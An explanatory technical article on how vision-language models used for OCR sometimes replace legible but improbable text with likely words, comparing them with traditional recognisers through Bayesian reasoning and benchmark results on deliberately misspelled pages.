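# Language priors overriding visual evidence in vision-language model transcription

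## How recognisers and generative models turn a page into text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text, such as a scanned page, into characters that a computer can search and edit. For most of its history, OCR relied on engines that classify the shapes on the page. Practitioners are now replacing many of these engines with vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a prompt and generate text. VLMs often match or beat the older engines on standard tests (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*), and a single VLM can also handle page layout and answer questions about the document. But a VLM also has a language prior, an expectation of what the text will be that is independent of the image. Sometimes this expectation outweighs the visual evidence, meaning the information in the image that favours one reading over another, and the VLM outputs a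 likely but incorrect word.

A traditional recogniser, such as Tesseract, Kraken or docTR, maps line or word images to characters without a generative language model. In an invented example, a book prints "He burned the letters" in worn type, with the r touching the n. A traditional recogniser might return "He bumed the letters", while a VLM might return "He buried the letters". A spelling checker would flag "bumed", but a reader would have to go back to the page to notice that "buried" is wrong. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difference in printed Ancient Greek. When a VLM substitutes one whole word for another, the new word is typically a real one, while traditional engines tend to produce a non-word.

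### Counting errors

The usual scores compare an output with a reference transcription. Let S be the number of misread units, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones, and N the length of the reference. Then

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where the scorer takes the smallest set of edits that accounts for the difference. With characters as the units this is the character error rate (CER), and with words it is the word error rate (WER). "He burned the letters" has 21 characters, counting spaces, and four words. "Bumed" has an m where the r should be and lacks the n, so its CER is 2/21, or 9.5%. "Buried" has one wrong letter, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. The WER is 1/4, or 25%, for both. So the mistake that is harder to catch gets the better CER, and WER cannot tell the two apart.

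Either rate can exceed 100% if the output contains enough extra text. Both also depend on what the scorer ignores, so an error rate from one study is a poor guide to an error rate from another. Lee and colleagues strip special characters and collapse spaces before they count, and for Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, they count only characters. On the Greek pages of Karamolegkou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM from Alibaba, has a median CER of 8.0% when accents and breathings are counted and 4.0% when they are ignored.

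### Traditional recognisers

A traditional recogniser begins by finding the text. In Tesseract, a well-known open-source engine, layout analysis locates the lines and a neural network then processes each line as a separate image, according to the project's overview of version 4. The network moves along the line in narrow vertical strips. At each step, it outputs a score for every character in its set and one for "null", which means no new character. Its recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) layers pass information from strip to strip, so neighbouring shapes can affect the scores at each position.

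These scores still have to become a string. A wide letter covers several steps and a narrow one perhaps a single step, and nobody has marked where each letter begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method that Tesseract's LSTM engine uses for this, has a simple rule: fold equal neighbours into one, then delete the nulls. Smith (2015), in *recodebeam.h*, a file of Tesseract's source code, gives an example with two characters and nine steps:

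| Step | X | Y | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Taking the top-scoring label at each step gives null, X, X, null, null, Y, Y, X, null. Merging consecutive repeats and then deleting the nulls leaves XYX. The null also makes double letters possible, because the two t's in "letters" would merge into one without a null between them.

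Many different paths collapse to the same string, and CTC defines the probability of a string s as the sum over all of them:

P(s | image) = Σ over paths π that collapse to s of Π over steps t of p_t(π_t)

The single best path in the example has a probability of only about 0.16, even though the answer is obvious. Steps 1 and 3 can each be X or null, and step 6 can be anything, without changing the result. The twelve resulting paths have a combined probability of about 0.84. Smith calls the full sum intractable, and Tesseract approximates it by adding up the scores at undecided steps like these.

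This design limits the possible errors. Each step yields at most one character, so the width of the image caps the length of the string. The characters can come only from the loaded set, which, according to Tesseract's manual, is determined by the language the user chooses. The network also computes its table of scores from the image alone, so a misread letter at step 10 is never an input at step 11.

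Such engines do have some expectations about language, so the common claim that they "have no language model to override the visual evidence", as Lee and colleagues write, is too strong. Choosing a language in Tesseract loads a word list along with the character set, and the search through the scores favours words on the list. Smith (2013), in *lstmrecognizer.cpp*, sets a default ratio of 2.25 between dictionary and non-dictionary words, plus a small offset "to give the dictionary a chance". Version 5.0.0 has the same two constants. Some pipelines also run a spelling checker or a separate language model over the finished text, a stage that slavadubrov (2026), in *The Definitive Guide to OCR in 2026*, counts as a standard part of the older design.

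Still, the word list has only a weak influence on the output. Tesseract keeps separate candidates for dictionary and non-dictionary strings, so it can still choose a string that is on no list if the shapes support it. Des Bw (2023), in *Dictionary?*, asked on the Tesseract mailing list whether the word list does anything. Zdenko Podobny recalled tests of the older, pre-LSTM engine in which dictionaries improved results by 10–15% on common text. He added that putting a word on the list had never guaranteed its recognition, and that the usual advice for serial numbers was to switch the list off. The manual gives the settings for doing so.

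The recurrent layers hold a second prior, which no setting removes. Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, trained a small LSTM recogniser on 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*. They tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, with the characters in normal order and then shuffled, in fonts not used in training. Shuffling raised the CER from 0.5% to 2.9% in Arial Narrow and from 7.2% to 8.6% in Times, but only from 2.4% to 2.6% in bold Comic. A network that responded only to shapes should do equally well on both versions.

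To test how far this prior reaches, Sabir and colleagues fed the network letter sequences of increasing length that were frequent in the training books, and the errors stopped falling at about five letters. Within that window the effect on a single letter could be large. In Arial Narrow, the network misread j close to 30% of the time in sequences with no familiar part, 6.6% of the time in familiar pairs, and never in familiar sequences of four. In Times, however, it got e wrong in roughly 72% of cases, mostly reading it as c, and longer familiar sequences did not help. The images were synthetic and the network was small, so the exact figures matter less than the general finding that the prior spans about the length of a short word and sometimes corrects a doubtful letter but sometimes has no effect.

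### Vision-language models

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The software first scales the page image to fit a pixel limit and cuts it into a grid of small square patches. The grid isn't aligned with the text, so one patch may hold half a letter and its neighbour the other half plus the start of the next. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates every vector with information from other patches. The connector then projects these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent pieces of text. The resulting vectors, called vision tokens, are all that the language model receives of the page.

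In Qwen2.5-VL, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, and the connector merges each block of four patches into one vision token. Karamolegkou and colleagues capped each image at 1,003,520 pixels, which limits olmOCR-2-7B, a transcription model derived from Qwen2.5-VL, to 1,280 vision tokens per page. Some models compress a page much further.

The language model now acts as an autoregressive decoder, which means that it writes text one token at a time, each conditioned on the image and on the text already written. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding the software takes the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs the decoder again. The process ends when the decoder outputs a special end token. For an image v, a prompt q and an output of n tokens,

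P(y₁ … yₙ | v, q) = Π from i = 1 to n of P(yᵢ | v, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The important term is y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ on the right, which CTC's per-step scores lack. Once a VLM has output "He buried", those words become input for everything that follows, just as they would if the page had contained them.

Most decoders of this kind also learned to continue text, from very large amounts of it, before they received any images. This training produces the language prior, which is far richer than a word list or a five-letter window because it includes grammar, topic and well-known passages. The prior is stored in the same weights that process the vision tokens, and a VLM has no setting that turns it off, whereas a Tesseract user who wants serial numbers can turn off the dictionary.

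The decoder's vocabulary consists mostly of frequent pieces of words. Developers typically build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair as a new entry, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as single entries because their letters often occur together, but the decoder has to assemble rare strings from fragments.

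Lee and colleagues give the example of a page that contains the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem". The correct spelling is probably one token, while the typo might need four, say "pr", "b", "ol" and "em", though the exact split differs between vocabularies. The decoder can then write "problem" by selecting one common token. To copy the typo, it would have to select the right fragment four times in a row, and after "pr" it would have to reject every continuation that leads to an ordinary word. For a CTC recogniser, both strings are seven characters long, and the shapes on the page have to support each character.

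Text in a script that is rare in the training data is in a similar position. DeepSeek-OCR, a transcription model with about three billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,827 tokens. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that only 862 of them are compatible with Greek, so the model must assemble many of the accented forms of Ancient Greek from fragments. At every step it can also output any of the other 128,000 or so tokens, including Latin letters and pieces of markup, even when the page contains only Greek.

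So the architecture fixes neither the alphabet nor the length of the output. The end token is a vocabulary entry, chosen by probability like any other. A decoder caught in a loop can repeat a phrase until it reaches an external limit, which Karamolegkou and colleagues set at 2,048 tokens. They saw runaway repetition, stray markup and wrong-script letters only in VLM output, and they attribute these errors to this open-ended generation.

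### From engines to document models

Tesseract began at Hewlett-Packard in 1985 and became open source in 2005, after which Google took over its development. Through version 3, it worked by recognising character patterns. Version 4 added an LSTM line recogniser that originated in OCRopus, another family of engines. Generative models followed in the early 2020s. In 2022, Geewook Kim and colleagues at the Korean company Naver presented Donut, which replaced the separate recogniser with an encoder that processes the page image and an autoregressive decoder that generates the content. A year later, Lukas Blecher and colleagues at Meta used the same design for Nougat, which converts scientific papers, including their formulas, into marked-up text.

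Today's document VLMs keep that arrangement but usually end with a much larger language model. Some, such as the Qwen3-VL family, are general-purpose VLMs that people also use for transcription. Others, such as olmOCR-2, DeepSeek-OCR and LightOnOCR, are OCR-specialised VLMs, which had further training mainly on transcribing documents. The specialised models often start from a general one, as olmOCR-2 does, and so inherit its language priors. Lee and colleagues suppose that training on documents weakens those priors without removing them.

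## What probability predicts when image and expectation disagree

When a reader expects one word but the page looks more like another, probability theory gives a rule for weighing the expectation against the visual evidence. Engineers built OCR systems and spelling correctors on this rule decades before VLMs existed. The rule also distinguishes sensible uses of expectations from harmful ones.

### The noisy-channel account

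Suppose that someone writes a text t, and that the pen, the years and the scanner turn it into an image v. The transcriber has only v. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each candidate text:

P(t | v) = P(v | t) × P(t) / P(v)

The likelihood, P(v | t), is the probability that the text t would have produced the image v. Engineers call the process that turns the text into the image a noisy channel. The prior, P(t), is the probability of the text before anyone looks at the image. P(v) is the same for every candidate text, so the best guess is the text with the highest product of likelihood and prior.

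Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading damaged print as a statistical decision. *Decision making in Markov chains applied to the problem of pattern recognition* (1967) extended the idea to letters that depend on their neighbours, with tests on legal text and names. Neuhoff (1975), in *The Viterbi algorithm as an aid in text recognition*, searched for the most probable English text given the output of an existing character reader.

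Noisy channel models of spelling correction treat the typist as the channel (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990, *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*). *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) describes a program called CORRECT, which takes a word rejected by the Unix spelling checker and lists the dictionary words one typing error away. It then multiplies each word's frequency by the probability of the error that would produce the rejected word. For "acress", the candidates are actress, cress, caress, access, across and acres. Human judges were very reluctant to choose among such candidates until they saw a line or two of context.

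Kopec, Said and Popat (2002), in *N-Gram Language Models for Document Image Decoding*, applied the scheme to whole page images. Their model of printing places ideal letter shapes on a page, and their channel then flips each pixel between black and white with a fixed probability. In simplified form, they ranked candidate texts by

score(t) = log P(v | t) + λ log P(t)

The logarithms turn the product into a sum, and λ is the weight on the prior. Bayes's rule corresponds to λ = 1. But both terms are estimates, so Kopec and colleagues chose the λ that gave the fewest errors.

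### Smith or Smyth

In an invented example, an entry in a parish register reads either "Smith" or "Smyth", and the third letter is a blur. Dividing Bayes's rule for one name by Bayes's rule for the other gives the odds:

P(Smith | v) / P(Smyth | v) = [P(v | Smith) / P(v | Smyth)] × [P(Smith) / P(Smyth)]

The parish has seven Smiths for every Smyth, so the prior ratio is 7. The likelihood ratio comes from the pixel-flipping channel, assuming that the scan gets each pixel right 75% of the time. Only the pixels where an i and a y differ affect it. Each one that matches the y is three times as probable if the clerk wrote Smyth (0.75/0.25), and each one that matches the i is three times as probable if the clerk wrote Smith. If one more of these pixels matches the y than the i, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 for Smyth. Smith is still more probable despite the image, because its odds are 1/3 × 7,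 or 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

With a better scanner that gets 90% of the pixels right, each differing pixel counts 9 to 1. Two more of them match the y than the i, so the image favours Smyth by 81 to 1. Combined with the prior of 7 to 1 against Smyth, this gives odds of 81 to 7 in its favour, or a probability of 92%. The rare name becomes the more probable reading when the image favours it by more than the prior favours the common one, which in this parish is 7 to 1.

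Suppose the register has 100 entries with exactly the first, worse blur, of which 70 are Smith and 30 are Smyth, matching the calculated probabilities. The calculation is the same for every entry, so all 100 are transcribed as Smith. All 30 Smyth entries are therefore wrong, and anyone who searches the transcription for the Smyth family will find nobody.

Yet no other way of naming these entries makes fewer errors on average. A reader who went by the image alone would write Smyth 100 times and get 70 wrong. Picking names at random in a 70 to 30 ratio would keep the totals about right but produce 42 errors on average (70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7). Choosing the most probable reading each time produces 30 errors, all on the rare form.

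This calculation assumed that the prior was accurate, and for rare words it often isn't. The simplest way to estimate a prior is to count words in a training text, but Church and Gale point out that a word missing from that text gets a prior of zero, which no image can outweigh. More training text doesn't fully solve this. Ray Smith, in *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR*, argues that a language model is never complete, because the list of infrequent words has no practical end. His example is a damaged word that could be "and" with a broken n or "arid" with a missing dot. Because "and" is so much more common, the word will be read as "arid" only if the context is decisive. Dar-Shyang Lee and Smith, both at Google, found a similar problem in books, where the words most specific to a book's topic were often passed over because they were rare in general text.

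### Three ways to get a wrong "Smith"

If the clerk wrote Smyth and the output has Smith, the mistake can have three different causes, depending on what the image showed:

| Image | Image favours Smyth by | Most probable name, given the 7:1 prior | Cause of the output "Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 3 to 1 | Smith (70%) | The prior decides a close case |
| Clear | 81 to 1 | Smyth (92%) | The prior overrides the image |
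| Unreadable | 1 to 1 | Smith (87.5%) | The model fills a gap |

With the ambiguous image, the prior rightly decides. This particular entry comes out wrong, but the same decision is right seven times in ten.

With the clear image, the output contradicts the calculation, and this is the only case where the prior overrides the evidence in the strict sense. Giving the prior too much weight is enough to cause this. With λ = 2.5, a prior of 7 to 1 counts as about 130 to 1 (7 to the power 2.5), which outweighs even the clear image. Ray Smith describes a real case in which a development version of Tesseract read 8½” as "oven" because it chose the best dictionary word it could assemble from the character candidates, however poorly they fitted the shapes.

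The unreadable image gives no evidence for one name over the other, so the probability of each is just its prior. "Smith" is a good guess, but a careful transcriber would mark the word as illegible. Whether a VLM does so depends partly on whether its training rewarded guesses.

Lee and colleagues distinguish overriding from gap-filling when they compare their benchmark with earlier work by He and colleagues, who blurred or covered characters and expected a model to leave out whatever it could not see. Lee and colleagues instead changed the characters and printed them legibly, so the image always contained enough evidence for the right answer. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

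### The case for priors

On ordinary text, priors remove far more errors than they cause. Kopec and colleagues tested their system on a scanned journal article in a typeface where l and capital I look the same. Using shapes alone, it got 2.5% of the characters wrong, with output like "remoteIy sensed irnagery". Adding a prior over five-character sequences, trained on an encyclopedia, cut this to 0.5%. The corrected text still contains "The rational was", presumably a typo for "rationale" in the original article, because a five-character window gives no reason to change it. A VLM's prior includes grammar, which favors changing "rational" to "rationale".

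Most of the accuracy still came from the image. When Kopec and colleagues ranked the same 100 candidates by the prior alone, the error rate was 0.8% with one way of scoring unseen letter sequences and 3.4% with another, which is worse than using no prior. They also tested artificially degraded images of Shakespeare's sonnets. The prior helped most at intermediate noise, where a simple two-character model cut errors from 1.03% to 0.16%. It did not help on the cleanest images. On the noisiest, it halved the errors but often could not select the right text because none of the 20 candidates contained it.

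In *A Generative Probabilistic OCR Model for NLP Applications*, Kolak, Byrne and Resnik got a similarly large gain by correcting finished OCR output. They ran a French Bible through an English OCR engine, and their model reduced the word error rate from 18.3% to 6.8%. The model correctly changed "la ter- re" to "la terre", but when given "ter- re" alone, it returned "mer se". The test was favourable, however, because they had put every word of the test text in the model's vocabulary.

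Kopec and colleagues had a similar advantage, because the encyclopedia contained practically every letter sequence in their article. Their best setting treated any sequence missing from the encyclopedia as all but impossible, which did no harm on that article. On a page with "prbolem" or an unusual surname, the same setting could rule out the correct reading.

The benefit also shrinks as recognition improves. Ray Smith simulated a recogniser on a very large collection of words from Google Books, using odd decades to build the language model and even decades to test it. At its best weight, a model of three-word frequencies cut word errors from 8.4% to 2.7% when the recogniser misread 2% of shapes, but only from 0.84% to 0.52% when it misread 0.2%, because frequent words had begun to displace correct but rarer ones. A rule that never changed a word already in the dictionary did much better,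 reducing errors to 0.65% and 0.03% respectively. The simulation was idealised, with perfectly separated letters and a dictionary that covered nearly every word, but the reason for the pattern is general. The most frequent word is the best guess when the recogniser is poor, but once it is accurate, a real word it has read is more likely to be right than a more common word one letter away.

I would expect nobody to object to a prior that repairs "irnagery".

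CORRECT treats a typist's slip as noise and recovers the word the typist meant. This doesn't suit a user who wants the text exactly as it stands on the page, because the slip is then part of the text and only what happened to the page afterwards is noise. Someone building a search index may prefer "problem" for a printed "prbolem", but an editor of historical letters or a lawyer checking a contract needs the typo.

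Chow's framework can accommodate such preferences, because it minimises the expected harm from errors under weights that the user sets in advance, and it allows the machine to reject a character instead of naming it. In the blurred register, writing Smith carries a 30% risk of error. If sending an entry to a person is less than 30% as bad as making an error, the machine should send all 100. If it has to choose a name, and misreading a Smyth as Smith is more than 7/3 times as bad as misreading a Smith as Smyth, it should write Smyth every time.

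### Where a VLM departs from the calculation

A VLM learns the combined probability directly, one token at a time, without separate terms for likelihood and prior. Even with perfect training, this probability would be right only for pages like those in the training data. Suppose those pages had 50 Smiths for every Smyth, and the image of a parish entry favours Smyth by 20 to 1. If the parish itself has only 7 Smiths for every Smyth, the more probable reading is Smyth, at odds of 20 to 7. A perfectly trained model would still output Smith, because the ratio in its training data makes the odds 50 to 20 in favour of Smith.

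Real training is also imperfect, and nothing in the architecture ensures that a VLM gives the image its proper weight. The effect can resemble a λ well above 1, though the balance may differ from word to word. It does differ between models. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than ordinary letter confusions did in one VLM, and more in another. Bayes's rule therefore gives a standard for judging a VLM's output but doesn't describe how the VLM produces it.

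### Predictions that experiments can test

If a language prior causes the errors, making the text less probable should produce more of them, even when the page stays equally legible. A recogniser with a weak prior should be much less affected. However, a higher error count alone doesn't prove that a prior is the cause. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that their results with altered letters fit prior-driven repair but could also mean that VLMs are worse at handling unfamiliar sequences.

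The direction of the errors is more informative, because a prior should turn Smyth into Smith far more often than the reverse. The model should also tend to transcribe an altered word as the original. Poor visual perception alone would produce a mixture of near misses, many of them non-words. Random codes have no familiar original, so errors on them should show less of this bias toward familiar text, except where part of a code resembles something common.

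As a page gets blurrier, or the decoder receives less visual detail, more of the errors should be common words. On a perfectly clear page, a model that weighed the image and its prior correctly would make almost no such errors, so frequent rewriting there would be evidence that the prior is overriding the image. The same blurred word should also be transcribed differently when the words around it change, as "ter- re" was after "la". If the prior alone produced a wrong word, that word should remain about as probable when the experimenter removes the image. Researchers call this comparison of the word's probability with and without the image "image gain".

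## Experiments with misspelled words on legible pages

To test whether a VLM gives its language prior too much weight, researchers need pages with words that are clearly legible but improbable. Ordinary scans contain few of these. Most printed words are predictable, so a model that guesses "problem" is usually right whether or not it used the image. Researchers therefore deliberately misspell some of the words in a text file, typeset it as a clean page image, and score the model's output against the misspelled text. If the model restores the original word, such as "problem" for "prbolem", that counts as an error, which researchers call rewriting.

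### The FaithC4 benchmark

Lee and colleagues, at Amazon, built a benchmark of this kind called FaithC4 from web text. It has 1,455 single pages, of which 500 are English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean. An English page has about 599 words in 9-point serif type. Each page exists in its original form and in versions with about 5% of the characters changed:

- In the scrambled version, the inner letters of some words change places, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
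- In the look-alike version, similar shapes replace the letters, as in "stsndord".
- In the random version, other letters replace the whole word, as in "xkpmewqi".

Only words of four or more letters qualify. Scrambling leaves some letters where they were, so changing 5% of the characters means altering more words (7.3% of the English words, against 4.1% in the random version). In Chinese, the software altered blocks of four characters instead of words, and there is no scrambled version.

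Lee and colleagues tested eight general-purpose VLMs, five OCR-specialised VLMs and two traditional recognisers. They prompted the general-purpose models for the text of the page without mentioning misspellings. The main result for each system is the rise in its error rate from the original pages to the altered ones. Warning two of the models about misspellings reduced the rise but did not eliminate it.

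On the original English pages, 13 of the 15 systems have a WER below 1.5%. On the altered pages, WER rises by up to 0.72 percentage points for the traditional recognisers, 3.42 for the specialised VLMs and 6.90 for the general-purpose ones. But the WER of Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, rises by at most 0.23 points, which is less than the largest increase for either traditional recogniser.

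These rises include errors on unaltered words, so they are not rewriting rates. olmOCR-2-7B's WER rises by 3.42 points on scrambled pages, where it misreads 4.8% of the scrambled words. Since those words make up 7.3% of the page, misreading them can add only about 0.35 points to the WER. Nearly all of the rise must come from errors on unaltered words.

### How often a VLM restores the original word

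To isolate rewriting, Lee and colleagues sorted errors on altered words by whether the output was the original word, a string within two edits of the altered word, a looser match, or something unrelated. On scrambled English words, olmOCR-2 output the original word in 58.63% of its errors, while Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash never did.

These percentages must be shares of the misread words, although the accompanying text describes them as shares of all altered words (for example, Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words"). The four groups add up to 100% for every system and none of them is for correct transcriptions, yet Tesseract gets more than 99% of the scrambled words right. In an earlier, English-only version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues explicitly define the same kind of figure as a share of misread words.

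The true frequency of rewriting takes one multiplication:

rewritten / all altered = (misread / all altered) × (rewritten / misread)

For olmOCR-2 this is 4.81% × 58.63%, or about 2.8%. The table does the same for every system on the scrambled English pages.

| System | Type | Misread, % of altered words | Rewritten, % of misread words | Rewritten, % of altered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 |
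| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 |
| Gemma4-E2B | General | 5.54 | 35.45 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General | 3.92 | 30.25 | 1.2 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised | 1.96 | 53.69 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Specialised | 5.95 | 13.52 | 0.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Specialised | 4.03 | 7.87 | 0.3 |
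| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 1.15 | 16.16 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General | 3.49 | 1.65 | 0.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The last column is approximate, because the misreading rate includes words missing from the output and the sorting into groups may not.

A page has about 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR-2 rewrites slightly more than one per page and InternVL3.5 about two. LightOnOCR-2 ranks second by share of errors but sixth by frequency, because it rarely misreads a scrambled word.

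Counting only exact restorations misses some errors that a prior probably caused. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the page has "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", and DeepSeek-OCR outputs "expected". A proofreader would find "expected" as hard to notice as "repeated", but only "repeated" would count as rewriting in the table.

The count can err in the other direction on look-alike words. Lee and colleagues describe some of the replacements, such as rn for m and cl for d, as indistinguishable at normal reading sizes. An engine that mistakes rn for m will restore the original word by accident. In the earlier experiment, Tesseract output the original word for about 15% of the look-alike words it misread, but for almost none of the scrambled ones. Scrambled words are therefore better evidence for a language prior.

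### Chinese and Korean pages

Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional recognisers suffer least, specialised VLMs more and general-purpose VLMs most, in all three languages. Averaging their figures over the systems of each type and over the kinds of alteration does give that order:

| Average rise in error rate (points) | Traditional | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (WER) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
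| Chinese (CER) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Korean (WER) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The individual systems fit this pattern much less well. On Chinese pages, the error rate of Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, falls slightly, which is the best change of any system. By the same measure, Tesseract does worse than Qwen3-VL-4B, and the specialised LightOnOCR-2 does worse than most of the general-purpose models. The general-purpose average is high largely because of two small Gemma 4 models. Without them it drops to 1.2 points, close to the specialised average. One of the two, Gemma4-E2B, already had a CER of 35% on unaltered Chinese, and it produced usable output in every condition for only 255 of the 500 pages.

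The traditional column for Chinese and Korean contains only Tesseract, since docTR supports neither language. Tesseract's WER on unaltered Korean is 40%, which makes any further rise hard to interpret. On random Korean strings, its error rate rises by 3.59 points, more than any VLM's.

The types overlap in English as well. On scrambled pages, olmOCR-2 deteriorates more than six of the eight general-purpose VLMs do. Someone choosing software would learn more from testing the particular model than from knowing its type. Lee and colleagues attribute the ordering to the strength of each type's language prior, but they assume that strength based on how the models were trained and don't measure it. Gemini-3-Flash fits this explanation poorly, since it is a general-purpose model with broad training on text but rewrote nothing.

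### Model size

A larger language model might be expected to have a stronger prior, and also to come with a better vision encoder. Lee and colleagues ran the English pages through several sizes of two model families. These are the rises in WER, averaged over the three kinds of alteration:

| Parameters (billions) | Qwen3.5 | Parameters (billions) | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.63 | 2 | 0.95 |
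| 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 8 | 1.37 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 30 | 1.38 |
| 27 | 1.19 | | |

Larger models are generally more accurate on unaltered pages. For altered pages, Lee and colleagues describe a low at 2 billion parameters, a peak at 4 billion and a plateau after that. Their numbers support this pattern only for Qwen3-VL, because the smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family has the largest rise.

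Even the Qwen3-VL pattern is doubtful. On scrambled pages, the 4-billion-parameter model's WER rises by 2.04 points in this comparison but by 3.31 in the main one. That difference is larger than the spread between model sizes, so the safest reading is that size has no clear effect.

The earlier experiment suggests that model size may change the kind of error. It compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a 235-billion-parameter model of the same family on scientific papers. The larger model made fewer errors. Scrambling lowered its F1, a word-level accuracy score, by 6.5 points, compared with 11.4 for the smaller model. But a greater share of the larger model's errors were hard to spot, because it replaced the scrambled word with the original in 69% of its misreadings, compared with 54% for the smaller model.

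### Scrambled Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues made a harsher test from Ancient Greek prose and classical Arabic books. The most extreme version shuffles letters across each sentence, keeping only the word lengths, so few real words remain. The table gives the median rise in CER from the clean page to this version.

| System | Greek (points) | Arabic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 2.8 | 2.5 |
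| Tesseract | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.5 | 26.2 |

In both languages, every VLM's CER rises more than any traditional engine's. All the rises are statistically significant except Tesseract's in Arabic. Shuffling whole words without changing their spelling raised the VLMs' median CER by at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic, so most of the added errors come from unfamiliar spelling rather than unfamiliar word order.

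Arabic poses an extra problem because its letters change shape according to their neighbours, so moving a letter also alters how it looks. Karamolegkou and colleagues recorded how many shapes changed on each page and found that this did not consistently predict the loss of accuracy.

The traditional engines got worse too, though much less than the VLMs. This fits Sabir and colleagues' finding that a line recogniser also learns common letter sequences.

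### Repair, or trouble with unfamiliar text?

The test by Karamolegkou and colleagues can't show whether the VLMs were correcting the text or just miscopying unfamiliar letter sequences. When the letters of a whole sentence are scrambled, there is no obvious original to restore, and character error rate (CER) doesn't distinguish errors that form real words from errors that form nonsense.

Several results from FaithC4 suggest that the models have trouble reading unfamiliar text. Qwen3-VL-4B misreads 3.95% of the scrambled words, including 1.2% that it restores to the original word. The other 2.7% is still about four times Tesseract's entire misreading rate. The errors on unaltered words can't be corrections of a misspelling either. InternVL3.5-4B misreads 5.6% of random strings, against 0.7% for Tesseract, although a random string gives no hint of the word it replaced. In the earlier experiment,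 each system produced the original word for fewer than 2% of the random strings it misread.

DeepSeek-OCR can change a nonword into a real word or into a different nonword. In the examples from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, it corrects "ayreadl" to "already" but transcribes the random string "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy".

All 13 VLMs in FaithC4 misread scrambled words more often than random strings, while the two traditional engines do about equally well on both. If unfamiliarity alone caused the VLMs' errors, random strings should be harder, since a scrambled word at least keeps the original word's letters. A language prior would explain the result, because only the scrambled word resembles something familiar. The comparison is imperfect because the scrambled pages contain nearly twice as many altered words, which may disrupt a VLM's output more generally.

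### One changed letter, and newer models

A cleaner test changes a word so slightly that it still looks almost familiar and has only one plausible correction. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) did this in *When VLMs Trust Context*, using signs and labels instead of pages. Their benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 generated pictures in which a sign carries a misspelled word and the scene suggests the correct one, such as "ieopard" for "leopard". The quality checks included a blind transcription of each sign, cropped out of its scene, to confirm that the misspelling was legible.

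Cheng and colleagues report rewriting as a share of all the pictures, so these rates need no conversion. Across 15 models, they range from 8.45% to 58.51%, with an average of 26%. The test includes newer general-purpose models than FaithC4 does:

| Model | Exact transcription (%) | Rewritten (%) | Other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
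| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 |

In all three models, more than 80% of the errors replace the misspelled word with its conventional spelling. If the models simply had trouble with unfamiliar strings, they would make far more near misses. Some smaller models do make near misses, and 18% of Qwen3-VL-8B's outputs are errors other than the conventional spelling. A few of the apparent corrections may also be visual misreadings. The correction rate reaches 60% when the misspelling swaps a lowercase l and i, which look alike.

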